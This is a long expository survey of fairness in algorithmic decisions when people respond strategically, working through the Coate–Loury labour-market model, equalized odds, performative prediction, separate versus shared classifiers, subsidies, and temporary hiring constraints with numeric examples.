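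These responses are simulated. The scores came from the survey, but none of the respondents trained because of the classifier. The 40 per cent figure also comes from a single classifier with unequal accuracy. In the pass/unclear/fail market, where the test is equally accurate for both groups, equalized odds eventually requires no sacrifice. The size of the sacrifice therefore reflects the quality of the data on black applicants more than a general property of equalized odds.

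The labels can also be wrong. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that a fairness constraint may seem to reduce accuracy only because the record of outcomes is biased. COMPAS researchers, for example, measure reoffending by arrests, which also depend on policing. Biased records can affect incentives in hiring too. Suppose that half of each group is qualified and that a rule accepts 75 per cent of qualified and 25 per cent of unqualified workers in both groups. If supervisors wrongly record a fifth of qualified B workers as unqualified, B's measured FPR is 33 per cent rather than 25. To equalize the measured rates, a firm would have to treat the groups differently, and the two groups' real incentives to become qualified would generally no longer match.

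### Firms that retrain and firms that foresee the response

Economists had long studied decisions that change the behaviour they depend on. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave machine learning a general theory of this problem, which they called performative prediction. The rule a firm deploys changes the data that the rule is meant to predict. For example, a traffic forecast changes traffic when drivers choose different routes because of it.

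People can respond to a classifier by changing only their features or by changing the label itself. A spammer who avoids certain words to get past a filter does the first, because the message is still spam. Fairness research on strategic behaviour began with this kind of gaming. Penn and Patty note that gaming does not change base rates, so it does not avoid the incompatibility theorem. A worker in the Coate–Loury model changes the label by becoming qualified, which leads to a better score. *Learning In Reverse Causal Strategic Environments With Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* calls this "reverse causal" and uses the Coate–Loury model as its main example.

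A firm can handle the response in two ways too. It can retrain, choosing the best threshold for the applicants it saw last time:

next threshold = the s that maximizes P(s, π), where π = G(β(current threshold))

This is Coate and Loury's adjustment process in other words. It comes to rest at a stable point, where the threshold is the best one for the applicants it produces. Or the firm can work out in advance how workers will respond and commit itself to a threshold:

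maximize P(s, G(β(s)))

The solution is called a performatively optimal point. In game theory, it is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the firm moves first and the workers follow. The stable point is a Nash equilibrium between the firm and the workers.

A firm that anticipates how workers will respond to its hiring rule can end a stereotype that retraining would preserve. In the original worked example, a firm that retrains never accepts anyone from B, because nobody in B is qualified in each new round of data. A firm with foresight compares what it would earn at every threshold after workers had responded, finds that 0.5 is best, and uses it for both groups. If two groups have the same training costs and the test works the same way for both, the firm faces the same calculation for each, so it has no reason to treat them differently. The firm must be large enough for its rule to influence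 how workers train, which Coate and Loury's employers are not.

Workers may still be worse off. In an earlier example, a firm gained three times as much from a good appointment as it lost from a bad one, and training costs were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The two kinds of firm would treat W workers in that market as follows.

| | Firm that retrains | Firm with foresight |
|---|---:|---:|
| Threshold | 0.31 | 0.44 |
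| Share qualified | 43% | 49% |
| Firm's profit per worker | 0.89 | 1.03 |
| Chance of the better job if qualified | 90% | 81% |
| Chance if unqualified | 48% | 32% |

The firm with foresight raises the threshold so that more workers train, and it earns more. Every worker is worse off, because qualified and unqualified workers are both less likely to get the job. The firm also has to commit to the higher threshold. Once 49 per cent of workers are qualified, it would earn more from those applicants by lowering the threshold to 0.26, and workers who expected this would train less.

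The paper on reverse causal strategic environments reports the same mixture of effects. It proves that in the simple Coate–Loury model, under certain conditions on wages and payoffs, foresight raises the employer's reward and the share of skilled workers, and makes the groups more equal. In simulations of a more elaborate labour market, the employer still gained and skills still rose, but workers' total welfare fell and disparities could persist.

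### Choosing a rule to change behaviour

In 2020, Jung and colleagues gave equalized odds a different kind of justification. They found that a court whose only aim is to minimize crime should use a rule with equal error rates across groups.

In their model, each person decides whether to commit a crime, and the court sees a noisy signal of guilt. The groups differ in what their members stand to gain from crime, perhaps because one group has fewer legal jobs open to it. Punishment deters a person only to the extent that it is more likely for the guilty than for the innocent, so the disincentive is again TPR − FPR, where a "positive" is now a conviction. Because the court can set a separate rule for each group, it minimizes total crime by minimizing crime in each group. A stronger disincentive never increases crime, so the court should make TPR − FPR as large as possible. It does this by convicting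 whenever the observed signal is more common among the guilty than among the innocent. This comparison does not depend on the group's opportunities, so both groups get the same threshold on the signal and the same error rates.

Earlier work had recommended a common threshold on the probability of guilt, which is the best rule if the crime rate is fixed and the court wants to avoid mistakes. That rule uses the crime rate in the defendant's group. Jung and colleagues object that nobody controls the group's crime rate, so using it weakens the link between what a person does and what happens to him.

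The argument also applies to an agency that wants to maximize the number of workers who train. With the signals of the worked example and ω and r both equal to 1, a threshold of 0.5 gives workers the strongest incentive to train, whatever their training costs. In this example, those costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for W and between 0 and 1.25 for B.

| | W under either rule | B, threshold that maximizes training | B, firm that retrains |
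|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Threshold | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| Share qualified | 50% | 40% | 37.5% |
| TPR | 75% | 75% | 61% |
| FPR | 25% | 25% | 14% |
| Share of those accepted who are qualified | 75% | 67% | 72% |

The firm that retrains its classifier holds B workers to a higher standard because fewer of them are qualified, and B loses a further 2.5 percentage points as a result. The rule that maximizes training gives the two groups equal error rates but does not satisfy predictive parity.

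How far this supports equalized odds depends on whether anyone has the aim that the proof requires. The court in Jung and colleagues' model counts the harm of convicting an innocent person only insofar as it weakens deterrence. An employer wants profit, not a skilled population, and even one with foresight would choose a threshold of 0.54 for B in this example. The result is more useful to a regulator. A common test for bias compares the least promising people accepted from each group, but those people are hard to identify. Error rates are easier to estimate, if reliable outcomes are available, because they are averages over a whole group.

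Jung and colleagues also consider a court that sees signals only for people whom the police have stopped. The best rule still has equal error rates among those who were stopped, but the disincentive is now the chance of being stopped multiplied by TPR − FPR. In hiring, the interview plays the role of the stop. If a firm interviews 80 per cent of W applicants and 40 per cent of B applicants, and applies the same rule to everyone it interviews, training is worth twice as much to W workers as to B workers, even though an audit of the interview stage alone would find equalized odds.

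The conclusion about error rates depends on signals meaning the same thing in both groups. Jung and colleagues show that it can fail when they don't. Lydia Liu and colleagues took up this problem the same year in a version of the Coate–Loury model with richer data.

### When one group has higher costs

The last table also shows the limit of equalized odds. This constraint gives B and W workers the same incentive to train, but the share who train is 10 percentage points lower among B workers because training costs them more.

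Somerstep and colleagues prove that this problem is general in a model where skill is a matter of degree. Workers start with some skill and can raise it at a cost, and the firm hires anyone whose assessment exceeds a threshold. The groups differ either in their starting skills or in the cost of improving, but not both. A rule that ignores group membership cannot make the groups equally productive, because the same incentives leave the disadvantaged group behind. Any threshold rule with equal error rates must ignore group membership. The firm chooses only one threshold for each group and cannot use it both to equalize treatment and to close the gap. In the example above, the firm could bring W down to B's 40 per cent by setting W's threshold at 0.28 or 0.72, but W's error rates would then differ from B's.

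The result changes when workers have many skills and the firm can choose how much weight to give each. Some skills respond to training and others do not. The weights on trainable skills influence what workers choose to learn. The weights on the other skills affect only who gets hired, so the firm can use them to equalize the groups' error rates. Somerstep and colleagues show that, with enough skills of both kinds, many combinations of weights make the groups equally productive and also satisfy equalized odds, predictive parity and demographic parity.

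The proof assumes normally distributed skills, quadratic costs and a separate action to improve each trainable skill. To find such weights in practice, the firm would also need an accurate model of how workers respond. The legal difficulty may be harder to overcome. The firm uses a different formula for each group, so two applicants with identical interviews can receive different decisions. American law restricts such treatment even when an employer is trying to prevent unequal results. Patty and Penn discuss a 2009 case in which the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because no black candidate would have been promoted.

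Penn and Patty's 2026 paper offers a simpler method that makes the unequal treatment explicit. They take differences in costs and in the quality of signals as permanent, and let the designer change the stakes, meaning what a person gains or loses from a decision. The designer first adds randomness where necessary to give both groups the same TPR and FPR. It then adjusts the stakes for each group until the same share of each chooses to comply, or in this case to train:

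G_b(ω_b(TPR − FPR)) = G_w(ω_w(TPR − FPR))

Under mild conditions a solution exists, and it gives both groups the same base rates, error rates and predictive values. In the example, TPR − FPR is 0.5 and W's stake is 1, so half of W trains. Half of B will also train if its stake is 1.25.

Governments already vary stakes this way when they scale fines to income or limit benefits to the poor. Penn and Patty do not recommend the practice in general. They add equal stakes to the things people might expect from a fair system, and show that this requirement can conflict with the others, though in a broad range of cases it does not. The conflict arises in hiring, where a stake of 1.25 means that the better job has to be worth a quarter more to a B worker than to a W worker who does the same work. Coate and Loury assume in their model that equal-pay laws forbid this difference.

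## Analysing scores that read groups differently

Coate and Loury assumed that equally qualified workers produce the same signals whichever group they belong to. This assumption often fails for real applications. Recommenders tend to describe competent men and women differently, and richer students can afford activities that poorer ones cannot. A classifier trained on such material may identify qualified applicants less reliably in one group than in the other.

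Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, extended the Coate–Loury model to this case, and presented the work at a conference on fairness in January 2020. They also replaced the single test score with any number of features, which is closer to what a hiring algorithm uses. They found that a colour-blind rule, which makes the two groups equally qualified in the original model, can itself keep the groups unequal when qualified people from each group look different to the firm.

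### Retraining one rule for two groups

The firm retrains after each round, as before, but now chooses the single rule that earns it the most from both groups together. If π is a group's qualified share, its choice is:

firm's rule = the one that maximizes the sum, over both groups, of group size × [π × TPR × x_q − (1 − π) × FPR × x_u]

A share G(ω(TPR − FPR)) of each group then trains, as in the original model, but the same rule may now have different true and false positive rates across groups. Liu and colleagues combine the firm's choice and the workers' response into a map from one round's qualified shares to the next round's. An equilibrium is a pair of shares that the map leaves unchanged.

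The firm might use one rule for everybody because the law restricts the use of group membership or because the firm has no record of it. Under a shared rule, the number of W workers who train affects the rule that B workers face.

### When some rule classifies everyone correctly

Machine-learning theorists call a problem realizable if some available rule makes no mistakes, which here means a TPR of 100 per cent and an FPR of zero in both groups. The firm then has no reason to use any other rule, however many workers are qualified, because this one accepts every worker it gains from and rejects every worker it would lose on. Training therefore raises a worker's chance of the job from zero to 100 per cent, so the share G(ω) of each group trains. This is the highest share that the job's value can support, and the only equilibrium in which anybody trains.

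Self-confirming stereotypes therefore depend on an imperfect test, because a firm with a perfect test never needs to use its beliefs about the group.

A nearly perfect rule is almost as good, at least for a single group. Suppose that training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the job is worth 0.8, and a good appointment earns the firm as much as a bad one loses. A perfect rule would lead 80 per cent of the group to train. If the firm's best rule rejects 1 per cent of qualified workers and accepts 1 per cent of unqualified ones, Liu and colleagues' theorem guarantees that a group starting anywhere between 10 and 90 per cent qualified will end up at least 72 per cent qualified. The guarantee weakens quickly for groups that start lower, because even rare mistakes matter when nearly every applicant is unqualified.

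### One threshold for two groups

Problems arise when each group has a perfect rule of its own but no rule is perfect for both. Liu and colleagues' simplest example, in the version worked out in their appendix, uses a score between 0 and 1. Members of one group are qualified exactly when they score above 0.4, and members of the other exactly when they score above 0.8. Call the first group, whose skill the score understates, B, and the second W. Within each group, qualified workers' scores are spread evenly above the dividing point and unqualified workers' scores below it. Training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups, and the job is worth 0.6 to a worker. To complete the example, suppose the groups are the same size and the firm gains 1 from hiring a qualified worker and loses 1 from hiring an unqualified one.

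The firm's decision comes down to applicants with scores between 0.4 and 0.8. All the B applicants in that range are qualified and all the W applicants are unqualified, but the firm has to treat them alike. It accepts them if there are more of the former, which means

π_b/0.6 > (1 − π_w)/0.8

If so, it sets the threshold at 0.4, and otherwise at 0.8. It is willing to choose a threshold in between only if the two sides are exactly equal.

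| | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.57 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of B qualified | 60% | 43% | 20% |
| Share of W qualified | 30% | 43% | 60% |
| TPR and FPR for B | 100%, 0% | 71%, 0% | 33%, 0% |
| TPR and FPR for W | 100%, 50% | 100%, 29% | 100%, 0% |
| Firm's profit per worker | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Stable? | Yes | No | Yes |

Each stable equilibrium gives one group a stronger incentive to train than the other. At a threshold of 0.8, two-thirds of qualified B workers fail, so training is a poor investment for them. At 0.4, half of unqualified W workers pass, so they have less need to train. The middle equilibrium gives both groups the same incentive but does not satisfy equalized odds, because the firm's only mistakes about B workers are rejecting qualified ones and its only mistakes about W workers are accepting unqualified ones.

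The middle equilibrium would not last. If both groups start at 45 per cent qualified, the firm chooses 0.4, and in the next round 60 per cent of B and 30 per cent of W are qualified. If both start at 40 per cent, the firm chooses 0.8, and the shares become 20 per cent of B and 60 per cent of W. Two groups that start equally qualified can thus be far apart after one round, and a small change in their shared starting point can determine which one falls behind.

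All three equilibria exist only if the value of the job lies between about 0.55 and 0.69. (The paper's statement of this result reverses the two limits, but the proof has them right.) Below that range, so few workers train that the lower threshold is unprofitable, and only the equilibrium at 0.8 remains. Above it, only the equilibrium at 0.4 remains.

In an article for Microsoft Research, Liu describes the same process in university admissions. Qualified students score above 1200 on the SAT in one group and above 1500 in the other, and the university at first admits everyone above 1400. Some qualified students in the first group are rejected, so fewer students in that group prepare. The university then finds fewer qualified students scoring between 1200 and 1500 and raises its threshold to 1500, which discourages the first group further.

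A firm with foresight would not solve the problem in the numerical example. If it could commit to any single threshold, it would choose 0.8, because that earns it the most. At that threshold the gap between the groups is widest, and only 40 per cent of all workers are qualified, compared with 45 per cent at a threshold of 0.4. *Learning In Reverse Causal Strategic Environments With Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* found that foresight makes groups more equal, but only under Coate and Loury's assumption that signals do not depend on group membership.

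### Many features, and markets that never settle

In the example above, members of group B get lower scores than equally qualified members of the other group. Liu and colleagues' second example shows that the groups can diverge even if neither has this disadvantage.

Suppose a firm measures how strongly recommendation letters praise an applicant's initiative and teamwork. In each group, some weighted combination of these two features separates qualified from unqualified people perfectly, but the right weights differ between the groups. The features follow a normal distribution that is the same in every direction, and the firm chooses the weights while the cut-off stays fixed. The mathematics is the same for any number of features.

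The angle between two sets of weights measures how different they are. If the firm's weights are a degrees away from the right ones for a group, it misjudges a share a/180 of that group's qualified members and the same share of its unqualified members. This gives

TPR − FPR = 1 − 2a/180

Suppose the right weights for B and W are 60 degrees apart, and the costs and the job's value are the same as in the previous example. If the firm uses W's weights, it judges W perfectly, and 60 per cent of W trains. It misjudges a third of B, and only 20 per cent of B trains. If it uses B's weights, the two groups' results swap. With weights halfway between the two, 40 per cent of each group would train.

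The outcome depends on which mistake costs the firm more. If the firm gains more from a qualified worker than it loses on an unqualified one, missing a qualified worker is the more costly mistake, so it uses the weights that suit the group with more qualified workers. That group then trains more, which reinforces the firm's choice. Both unequal outcomes are stable and the equal one is not. The firm also earns more at either unequal outcome. With a gain of 2 and a loss of 1, it earns 0.60 per worker there and 0.57 at the equal outcome, so it has no reason to keep the market equal.

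If an unqualified worker costs the firm more than a qualified one earns it, the market never settles. The firm cares most about screening out unqualified workers, so it uses the weights that suit the group with more of them. This encourages that group to train and discourages the other, so the firm switches weights in the next round. In the example, the qualified share is 60 per cent in B and 20 per cent in W in one round, and the reverse in the next. Mathematicians call this repeating pattern a limit cycle. An analyst with data from one round would conclude that the qualified share was three times as high in one group as in the other, and would reach the opposite conclusion with data from the next round.

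Retraining can fail in this way outside hiring too. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining may not converge when people respond strongly enough to the deployed model, and examines whether a stable rule is then hard to find by any method.

### Giving each group its own rule

The obvious remedy is to use a separate rule for each group, which Liu and colleagues call decoupling. It works well whenever each group has a perfect rule. In the score example, the firm sets a threshold of 0.4 for B and 0.8 for W, and 60 per cent of each group trains. The firm's profit per worker rises from at most 0.33 under a single threshold to 0.60. Separate weights also end the cycles in the second example. Liu and colleagues prove that when each group has a perfect rule, decoupling leaves no group worse off than under a shared rule, and at least one better off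 unless the shared rule was already perfect.

A B worker with a score of 0.5 is as qualified as a W worker with a score of 0.9, so the lower threshold for B does not lower the standard of skill. A regulator who saw only the thresholds could mistake this arrangement for a patronizing one.

The same remedy can do harm if signals overlap, so that no rule separates the qualified from the unqualified even within a group. A firm with separate rules then judges each group by its own record, as Coate and Loury's employers do. In the original worked example, signals mean the same thing in both groups and the tipping point is 15 per cent. Suppose B makes up a fifth of the population and starts at 10 per cent qualified, while W starts at 50 per cent.

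| Round | B under separate rules | B under one rule | W under one rule |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 4% | 48% | 48% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Under separate rules, the firm sets B a threshold of 0.90, which is too high to be worth training for. Liu and colleagues warn of this danger, that separate rules can hold a group at the low level where it started. Under a single rule, the firm acts on the average for all workers, 42 per cent, and sets everyone a threshold of 0.58, so B benefits from W's better record.

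They also show that the danger remains when the firm has more data about each applicant. For each possible belief π, the firm has a best rule, and the gap between that rule's TPR and FPR determines what share of workers would train. If that share exceeds π for some belief, then under conditions close to Coate and Loury's the group has at least two equilibria with some qualified workers. More features help only to the extent that they bring the firm closer to a perfect rule.

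Separate treatment has a more favourable effect in a model where candidates compete for a limited number of places. *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (2025) compares one contest for everyone with separate contests that select the same proportion of each group. With separate contests, the disadvantaged group faces a lower standard and its members put in more effort on average, as workers do in the Coate–Loury model when employers lower a very high standard.

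Mistaken beliefs are another reason for caution about separating groups. *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (2025) considers evaluators who are wrong about people's innate ability. If evaluators cannot see group membership, they notice only that overall results fall short of their expectations, and cannot attribute the shortfall to one group. If they can see group membership, they form a separate opinion of each group, even when a policy requires them to assess both with equal intensity, and those opinions influence how hard people work.

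### Making training cheaper

Liu and colleagues' other remedy is to subsidize training itself, for example by paying part of the tuition at a good school. Coate and Loury had thought it hard to subsidize efforts that nobody can observe. Liu and colleagues distinguish subsidizing training from subsidizing test coaching, which may raise students' scores without making them better qualified.

A subsidy always creates a better equilibrium than any existing one in which some workers train, even if signals overlap. At the old equilibrium, the firm's rule gives workers the same incentive as before, but the subsidy makes training worthwhile for more of them, so the qualified share exceeds what the firm expects. If the firm instead believed everyone was qualified, it would accept everyone, and nobody would have a reason to train. Some belief between these two must therefore match the actual qualified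 share exactly.

Retraining may not reach the new equilibrium, and the original worked example shows two ways it can fail. Training costs in that example initially range from 0.15 to 0.85, and the government now pays part of them.

| Subsidy | Best equilibrium | Result of retraining from 50% | Result of retraining from 0% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 61% | 61% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 69% | Alternates between 58% and 77% | Alternates between 58% and 77% |

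A subsidy of 0.10 improves the best equilibrium but does nothing for a group with no qualified members. The firm rejects everyone in that group, so training brings no reward, and even the cheapest training costs a worker 0.05 after the subsidy. A subsidy of 0.20 more than covers the cheapest training, so some workers train and the group no longer stays without qualified members. But the better equilibrium is now unstable. When 77 per cent of the group is qualified, the firm lowers its threshold so much that fewer workers train, and it then raises the threshold again.

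Subsidies matter more when one group faces higher costs, because a shared rule can magnify the difference. In the example with two sets of weights, suppose B's training costs are spread between 0 and 4 rather than 0 and 1, and the firm gains more from a good appointment than it loses on a bad one. If the firm used the weights that suit B, 15 per cent of B would train, but so would 20 per cent of W, even though those weights suit W poorly. W would have more qualified workers under either set, so the firm always ends up with W's weights, and the share of B that trains falls to 5 per cent.

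If a subsidy halves B's costs, 30 per cent of B would train under B's weights, and an equilibrium that suits B becomes possible. But a market that starts with W's weights keeps them, and B's qualified share rises only from 5 to 10 per cent. If the market did move to the new equilibrium, W's qualified share would drop from 60 to 20 per cent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off. It arises because both groups face the same rule. In Coate and Loury's model, subsidizing B has no effect on W.

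### The credit-score simulation

Liu and colleagues tested how the remedies perform when groups differ and signals also overlap. They used a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, which the Federal Reserve had summarized by race in a 2007 report. A person counted as having defaulted if they failed to pay a debt for at least 90 days during the following 18 to 24 months. The researchers fitted smooth curves to the scores of people who repaid and people who defaulted in each racial group. The two curves overlap heavily in every group, so no threshold comes close to separating repayers from defaulters perfectly.

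They then used these curves as the signals in their model. An applicant can invest in becoming able to repay, for instance by finding a stable job, and a bank uses only the score to decide whom to approve.

The first test compared one threshold for everybody with separate thresholds. With costs spread evenly between 0 and 1 in every group, separate thresholds raised the qualified shares of the white and Asian groups and lowered those of the black and Hispanic groups, all by less than three percentage points.

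The effects were larger when costs had two peaks, with many people facing costs near one value and many near another. Liu and colleagues ran this test with only the Asian and Hispanic groups. With peaks at 0.57 and 0.74, the Hispanic group had several stable equilibria under separate thresholds, and with peaks at 0.57 and 0.63, the Asian group did. If the initial qualified share was too low or too high, one of the groups ended up much less qualified than it would have been under a shared threshold. The researchers chose these cost distributions because they produce several equilibria. The test shows that separate rules can do serious harm with realistic scores, but it is not evidence that actual costs have this shape.

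The second test lowered the black group's average cost and left the other groups' averages at about 0.6. This generally raised the black group's qualified share under both kinds of rule, but large subsidies lowered the shares of other groups. With separate thresholds, however, the black group's share began to fall once its average cost dropped below 0.35. At an average of 0.30, the group was in a limit cycle, so the reported figure is an average over the cycle.

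Nobody in these data chose whether to become creditworthy in response to the bank's rule. Liu and colleagues say that their assumptions may not be realistic for lending and that the results are not policy recommendations. For example, a recession can cause a competent business owner to default regardless of any earlier investment. They consider the model a better fit for hiring, where acquiring skills usually makes a person more competent. They also assume that the firm knows every group's error rates exactly, although a real firm has to estimate them from limited samples and usually learns outcomes only for the people it hired.

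### Extensions since 2024

Somerstep and colleagues (2024) analysed a market with many skills, in which the firm can close a skill gap without unequal error rates. However, their analysis keeps Coate and Loury's assumption that the assessment works the same way for both groups. Penn and Patty's method, which equalizes error rates and then adjusts each group's stakes, does not need that assumption.

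They also showed that equal stakes can lead equal shares of both groups to train exactly when those shares coincide at some positive incentive. For example, if W's costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and B's between 0.25 and 0.75, an incentive of 0.5 leads half of each group to train, so the job can be worth the same to everyone. If B's costs are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1.25, a smaller share of B trains at any incentive that leaves some of the group untrained, and only unequal stakes can make the shares equal. Equal pay for equal work is therefore compatible with equal skills and equal error rates when one group's costs are more varied than the other's, but not when they are simply higher.

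Some newer work allows applicants to fake qualifications as well as acquire them. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) simulates two groups of equal size, one initially 70 per cent qualified and the other 20 per cent. A firm that expects applicants to respond to its rule sets higher thresholds for both groups than a firm that does not expect this. The firm that does not expect a response also misses its fairness goal, because it checks its fairness constraint against applicants as they were before they responded.

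Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, returned to credit scores. Their model has a bank that sets separate thresholds for two groups and decides how much weight to give fairness relative to its own losses. A loan raises the score of a borrower who repays and lowers the score of one who defaults, but people do not choose whether to invest. On the original data, more fairness always increases the bank's losses. After scores have changed, though, a bank that gave fairness only a little weight can have greater losses and more unfairness than if it had given fairness a larger weight. This happened in their credit-score experiments when they counted the bank's gains and losses only on the loans it made.

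The result depends on how the bank measures its losses. If it counts mistaken rejections as well as mistaken approvals, its losses can fall because applicants have become less qualified, so a gain for the bank is not evidence that borrowers are better off.

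## Designing temporary constraints and following their effects over time

A regulator can lift a constraint without losing its gains once firms would treat the groups equally without it. In the original worked example of the Coate–Loury model, one round of the equal-rate rule was enough to reach that point, but in a patronizing equilibrium no number of rounds is enough. In *Fairness at Equilibrium in the Labor Market*, Hu and Chen (2017) designed a constraint that was meant to become unnecessary, and they developed the analysis further the following year.

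### Equal hiring rates at the entrance only

In Hu and Chen's (2018) model, the labour market has two stages. Firms must hire the same share of each group into a temporary market, but they can hire whomever they like in the permanent market that follows.

1. Workers are born with different abilities, which have the same distribution in both groups.
2. Each worker chooses how much to invest in training. More training gives a better chance of becoming qualified. It costs less for able workers and for members of a group with a good reputation.
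3. Firms see how much each worker has invested and hire a fixed share of each group into the temporary market. Workers who miss out can never compete for a skilled permanent job.
4. Workers in the temporary market choose high or low effort. High effort makes a good result more likely, and it costs unqualified workers more.
5. Firms in the permanent market see each worker's past results and hire those with a good enough record.

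A worker's reputation is the share of good results in their record. A group's reputation is the share of all its members, including those who never got in, who have recently produced good results.

A worker puts in high effort if it costs no more than the skilled wage multiplied by the resulting increase in the chance of a good outcome. Firms in the permanent labor market encourage high effort by requiring a record close to what a worker who always put in high effort would achieve. They allow for some bad luck, but less as the record gets longer.

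Suppose B has the worse reputation, so training costs its members more. To hire the same share of both groups, firms must require less training from B workers. They then take equally able people from each group, for example the most able 40 per cent. The B entrants have trained less, so fewer of them are qualified at first. But the constraint lets in able B workers whom a common requirement would have excluded. Their good results raise B's reputation, which makes training cheaper for the next generation. Firms can then require more training from B workers while still hiring the same share. Eventually the two requirements are equal, and the constraint no longer affects whom firms hire.

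The 2017 paper assumed that the same share of entrants from each group would be qualified, so both groups performed equally well as soon as the constraint took effect. The 2018 paper lets the shares differ and argues that they converge. The central step is

gap in good results = [n_u(p_H − p_U) − n_q(p_H − p_Q)] × gap in qualified shares

Here n_u and n_q are the shares of unqualified and qualified entrants who make a low effort. The chance of a good result is p_H with high effort. With low effort, it is p_U for an unqualified worker and p_Q for a qualified one.

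The term in square brackets is always between −1 and 1. In an invented example, suppose p_H is 90 per cent, p_Q is 50 per cent and p_U is 30 per cent, and a quarter of qualified entrants and three-quarters of unqualified entrants make a low effort. The term is then 0.35. If 80 per cent of W entrants and 40 per cent of B entrants are qualified, 73 per cent of W entrants and 59 per cent of B entrants produce good results, so the 40-point gap in qualifications becomes a 14-point gap in results.

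The proof then relies on a gap in results causing an equal or smaller gap in the next generation's qualifications. In the example, the qualification gap would shrink from 40 points to at most 14, then 5, then 2. But Hu and Chen assume only that a better reputation makes training cheaper, and they set no limit on how much. If each point of difference in results caused more than about 2.9 points of difference in qualifications, the gap in this example would grow. Convergence therefore depends on reputation having only a moderate effect on training.

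### When everyone gains

Hu and Chen also prove that the equal outcome can be better for some people and worse for nobody when firms want more skilled workers than they can find, even at the highest wage they will pay. Firms might refuse to pay more because a higher wage would attract less able applicants, or because they have agreed among themselves to hold wages down.

In an invented example, abilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100, W workers make up 80 per cent of all workers, and firms hire 40 per cent of all workers into the temporary market. If firms set the same training requirement for everyone, they might hire W workers with abilities above 55 but B workers only with abilities above 80, because training costs B workers more. Qualified workers need an ability of at least 70 to make the effort that a permanent job requires.

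| Ability | One requirement for all | Equal hiring rates |
|---|---|---|
| W, 55 to 60 | Temporary job, no permanent job | No temporary job |
| B, 60 to 70 | No temporary job | Temporary job, no permanent job |
| B, 70 to 80 | No temporary job | Permanent job if qualified |

Firms gain able B workers, and the W workers who lose temporary jobs would not have kept skilled jobs anyway. However, this argument covers only permanent jobs, and those W workers do lose their temporary wages. If firms already had enough skilled workers, the additional B workers would also lower the skilled wage, including for W workers in permanent jobs.

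Holding all workers to the same requirement would not close the gap between the groups in this model, although a colour-blind rule does so in the Coate–Loury model. Group B's worse reputation keeps its members' training costs high, so fewer of them enter and the group's reputation stays low.

### Why the verdict differs from Coate and Loury's

Under both Hu and Chen's constraint and the patronizing equilibrium, firms hold B to a lower standard and B is initially less qualified. In the Coate–Loury model, this can last forever because untrained workers sometimes get the better job. In Hu and Chen's model, firms see how much each worker has invested and hire only those who meet the requirement. Those workers must then perform well to get a permanent job.

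The other important difference is that training costs never change in the Coate–Loury model, while in Hu and Chen's they fall as the group does better. In the pass/unclear/fail example, the equal-rate rule lowers B's qualified share but raises the share of B workers who are both qualified and in the better job from 34 to 44 per cent. That second share is the closest equivalent of Hu and Chen's group reputation, so their mechanism would lower B's training costs.

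Making training 2 per cent cheaper would eliminate the patronizing equilibrium. The equation for a self-confirming belief would change from π(1 − π) = 0.2464 to π(1 − π) = 0.2514, which has no solution because π(1 − π) is never more than 0.25. More B workers would train in each round until employers no longer promoted anyone who failed the test. This small change is enough because the patronizing equilibrium in this example exists only for a narrow range of payoffs. Where the equilibrium is more robust, training costs would have to fall further.

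To decide when to lift either rule, a regulator could track whether firms' standards for the two groups are converging. Hiring rates would help little because they are equal from the start.

### Ending a preference because it no longer pays

In *Allocating Opportunities in a Dynamic Model of Intergenerational Mobility*, Hoda Heidari and Jon Kleinberg arrive at a different kind of temporary preference. They model a society that can offer an opportunity, such as a university place, to a share α of its people in each generation. The objective is to maximize the number of recipients who succeed, with no weight given to equality.

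The society has an advantaged group, A, and a disadvantaged group, D, which differ in economic status rather than race. Ability a is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups. A person who gets the opportunity succeeds with probability σa in group D and σa + τ in group A. Success moves a D family into group A. A success one generation later counts γ times as much as a success now.

Choosing a D candidate over an A candidate with a slightly better chance costs the society a little now. If the D candidate succeeds, though, the next generation will have more advantaged candidates. The best policy therefore favours D as long as D's share of the population is above

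1 − (ασ/2τ)[1 + √(1 + 2τγ/(1 − γ))]

If the formula gives a negative number, the preference never ends, and if it gives more than 1 − α, the preference ends at 1 − α. Let α = 0.2, σ = 0.6 and τ = 0.4.

| Weight on the next generation (γ) | Share of D at which the preference ends |
|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 65% |
| 0.90 | 42% |
| 0.98 | Never |

The groups can still be unequal when the preference ends. With γ at 0.90, the society would stop favouring D while 42 per cent of its people were still disadvantaged, and none of them would get the opportunity afterwards. Both groups would then face the same threshold, but the most able D candidate has a 60 per cent chance of success, whereas the weakest A candidate the society accepts has a 79 per cent chance.

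The preference also has to be permanent if families fall out of group A more easily than they rise into it. In one set of simulations, the disadvantaged group D settled at 60 to 80 per cent of the population in societies where it began very large, and fell below about 30 per cent where it began smaller.

Nobody in this model decides whether to train, so a lower threshold cannot discourage anyone.

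### Assuming how people change

Hu and Chen derive each worker's response from what that worker stands to gain. Other research directly specifies how each decision changes a person. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), by Lydia Liu and four colleagues, is an influential early example. In its lending model, a borrower's credit score rises after repayment and falls after default, while a rejected applicant's score stays the same.

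The sizes of these changes determine whether a loan helps. Suppose repayment adds 75 points and default subtracts 150, the same two-to-one ratio Liu and her colleagues used. A borrower with a 75 per cent chance of repaying gains about 19 points on average from a loan, while one with a 60 per cent chance loses 15. Lending raises the expected score only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds.

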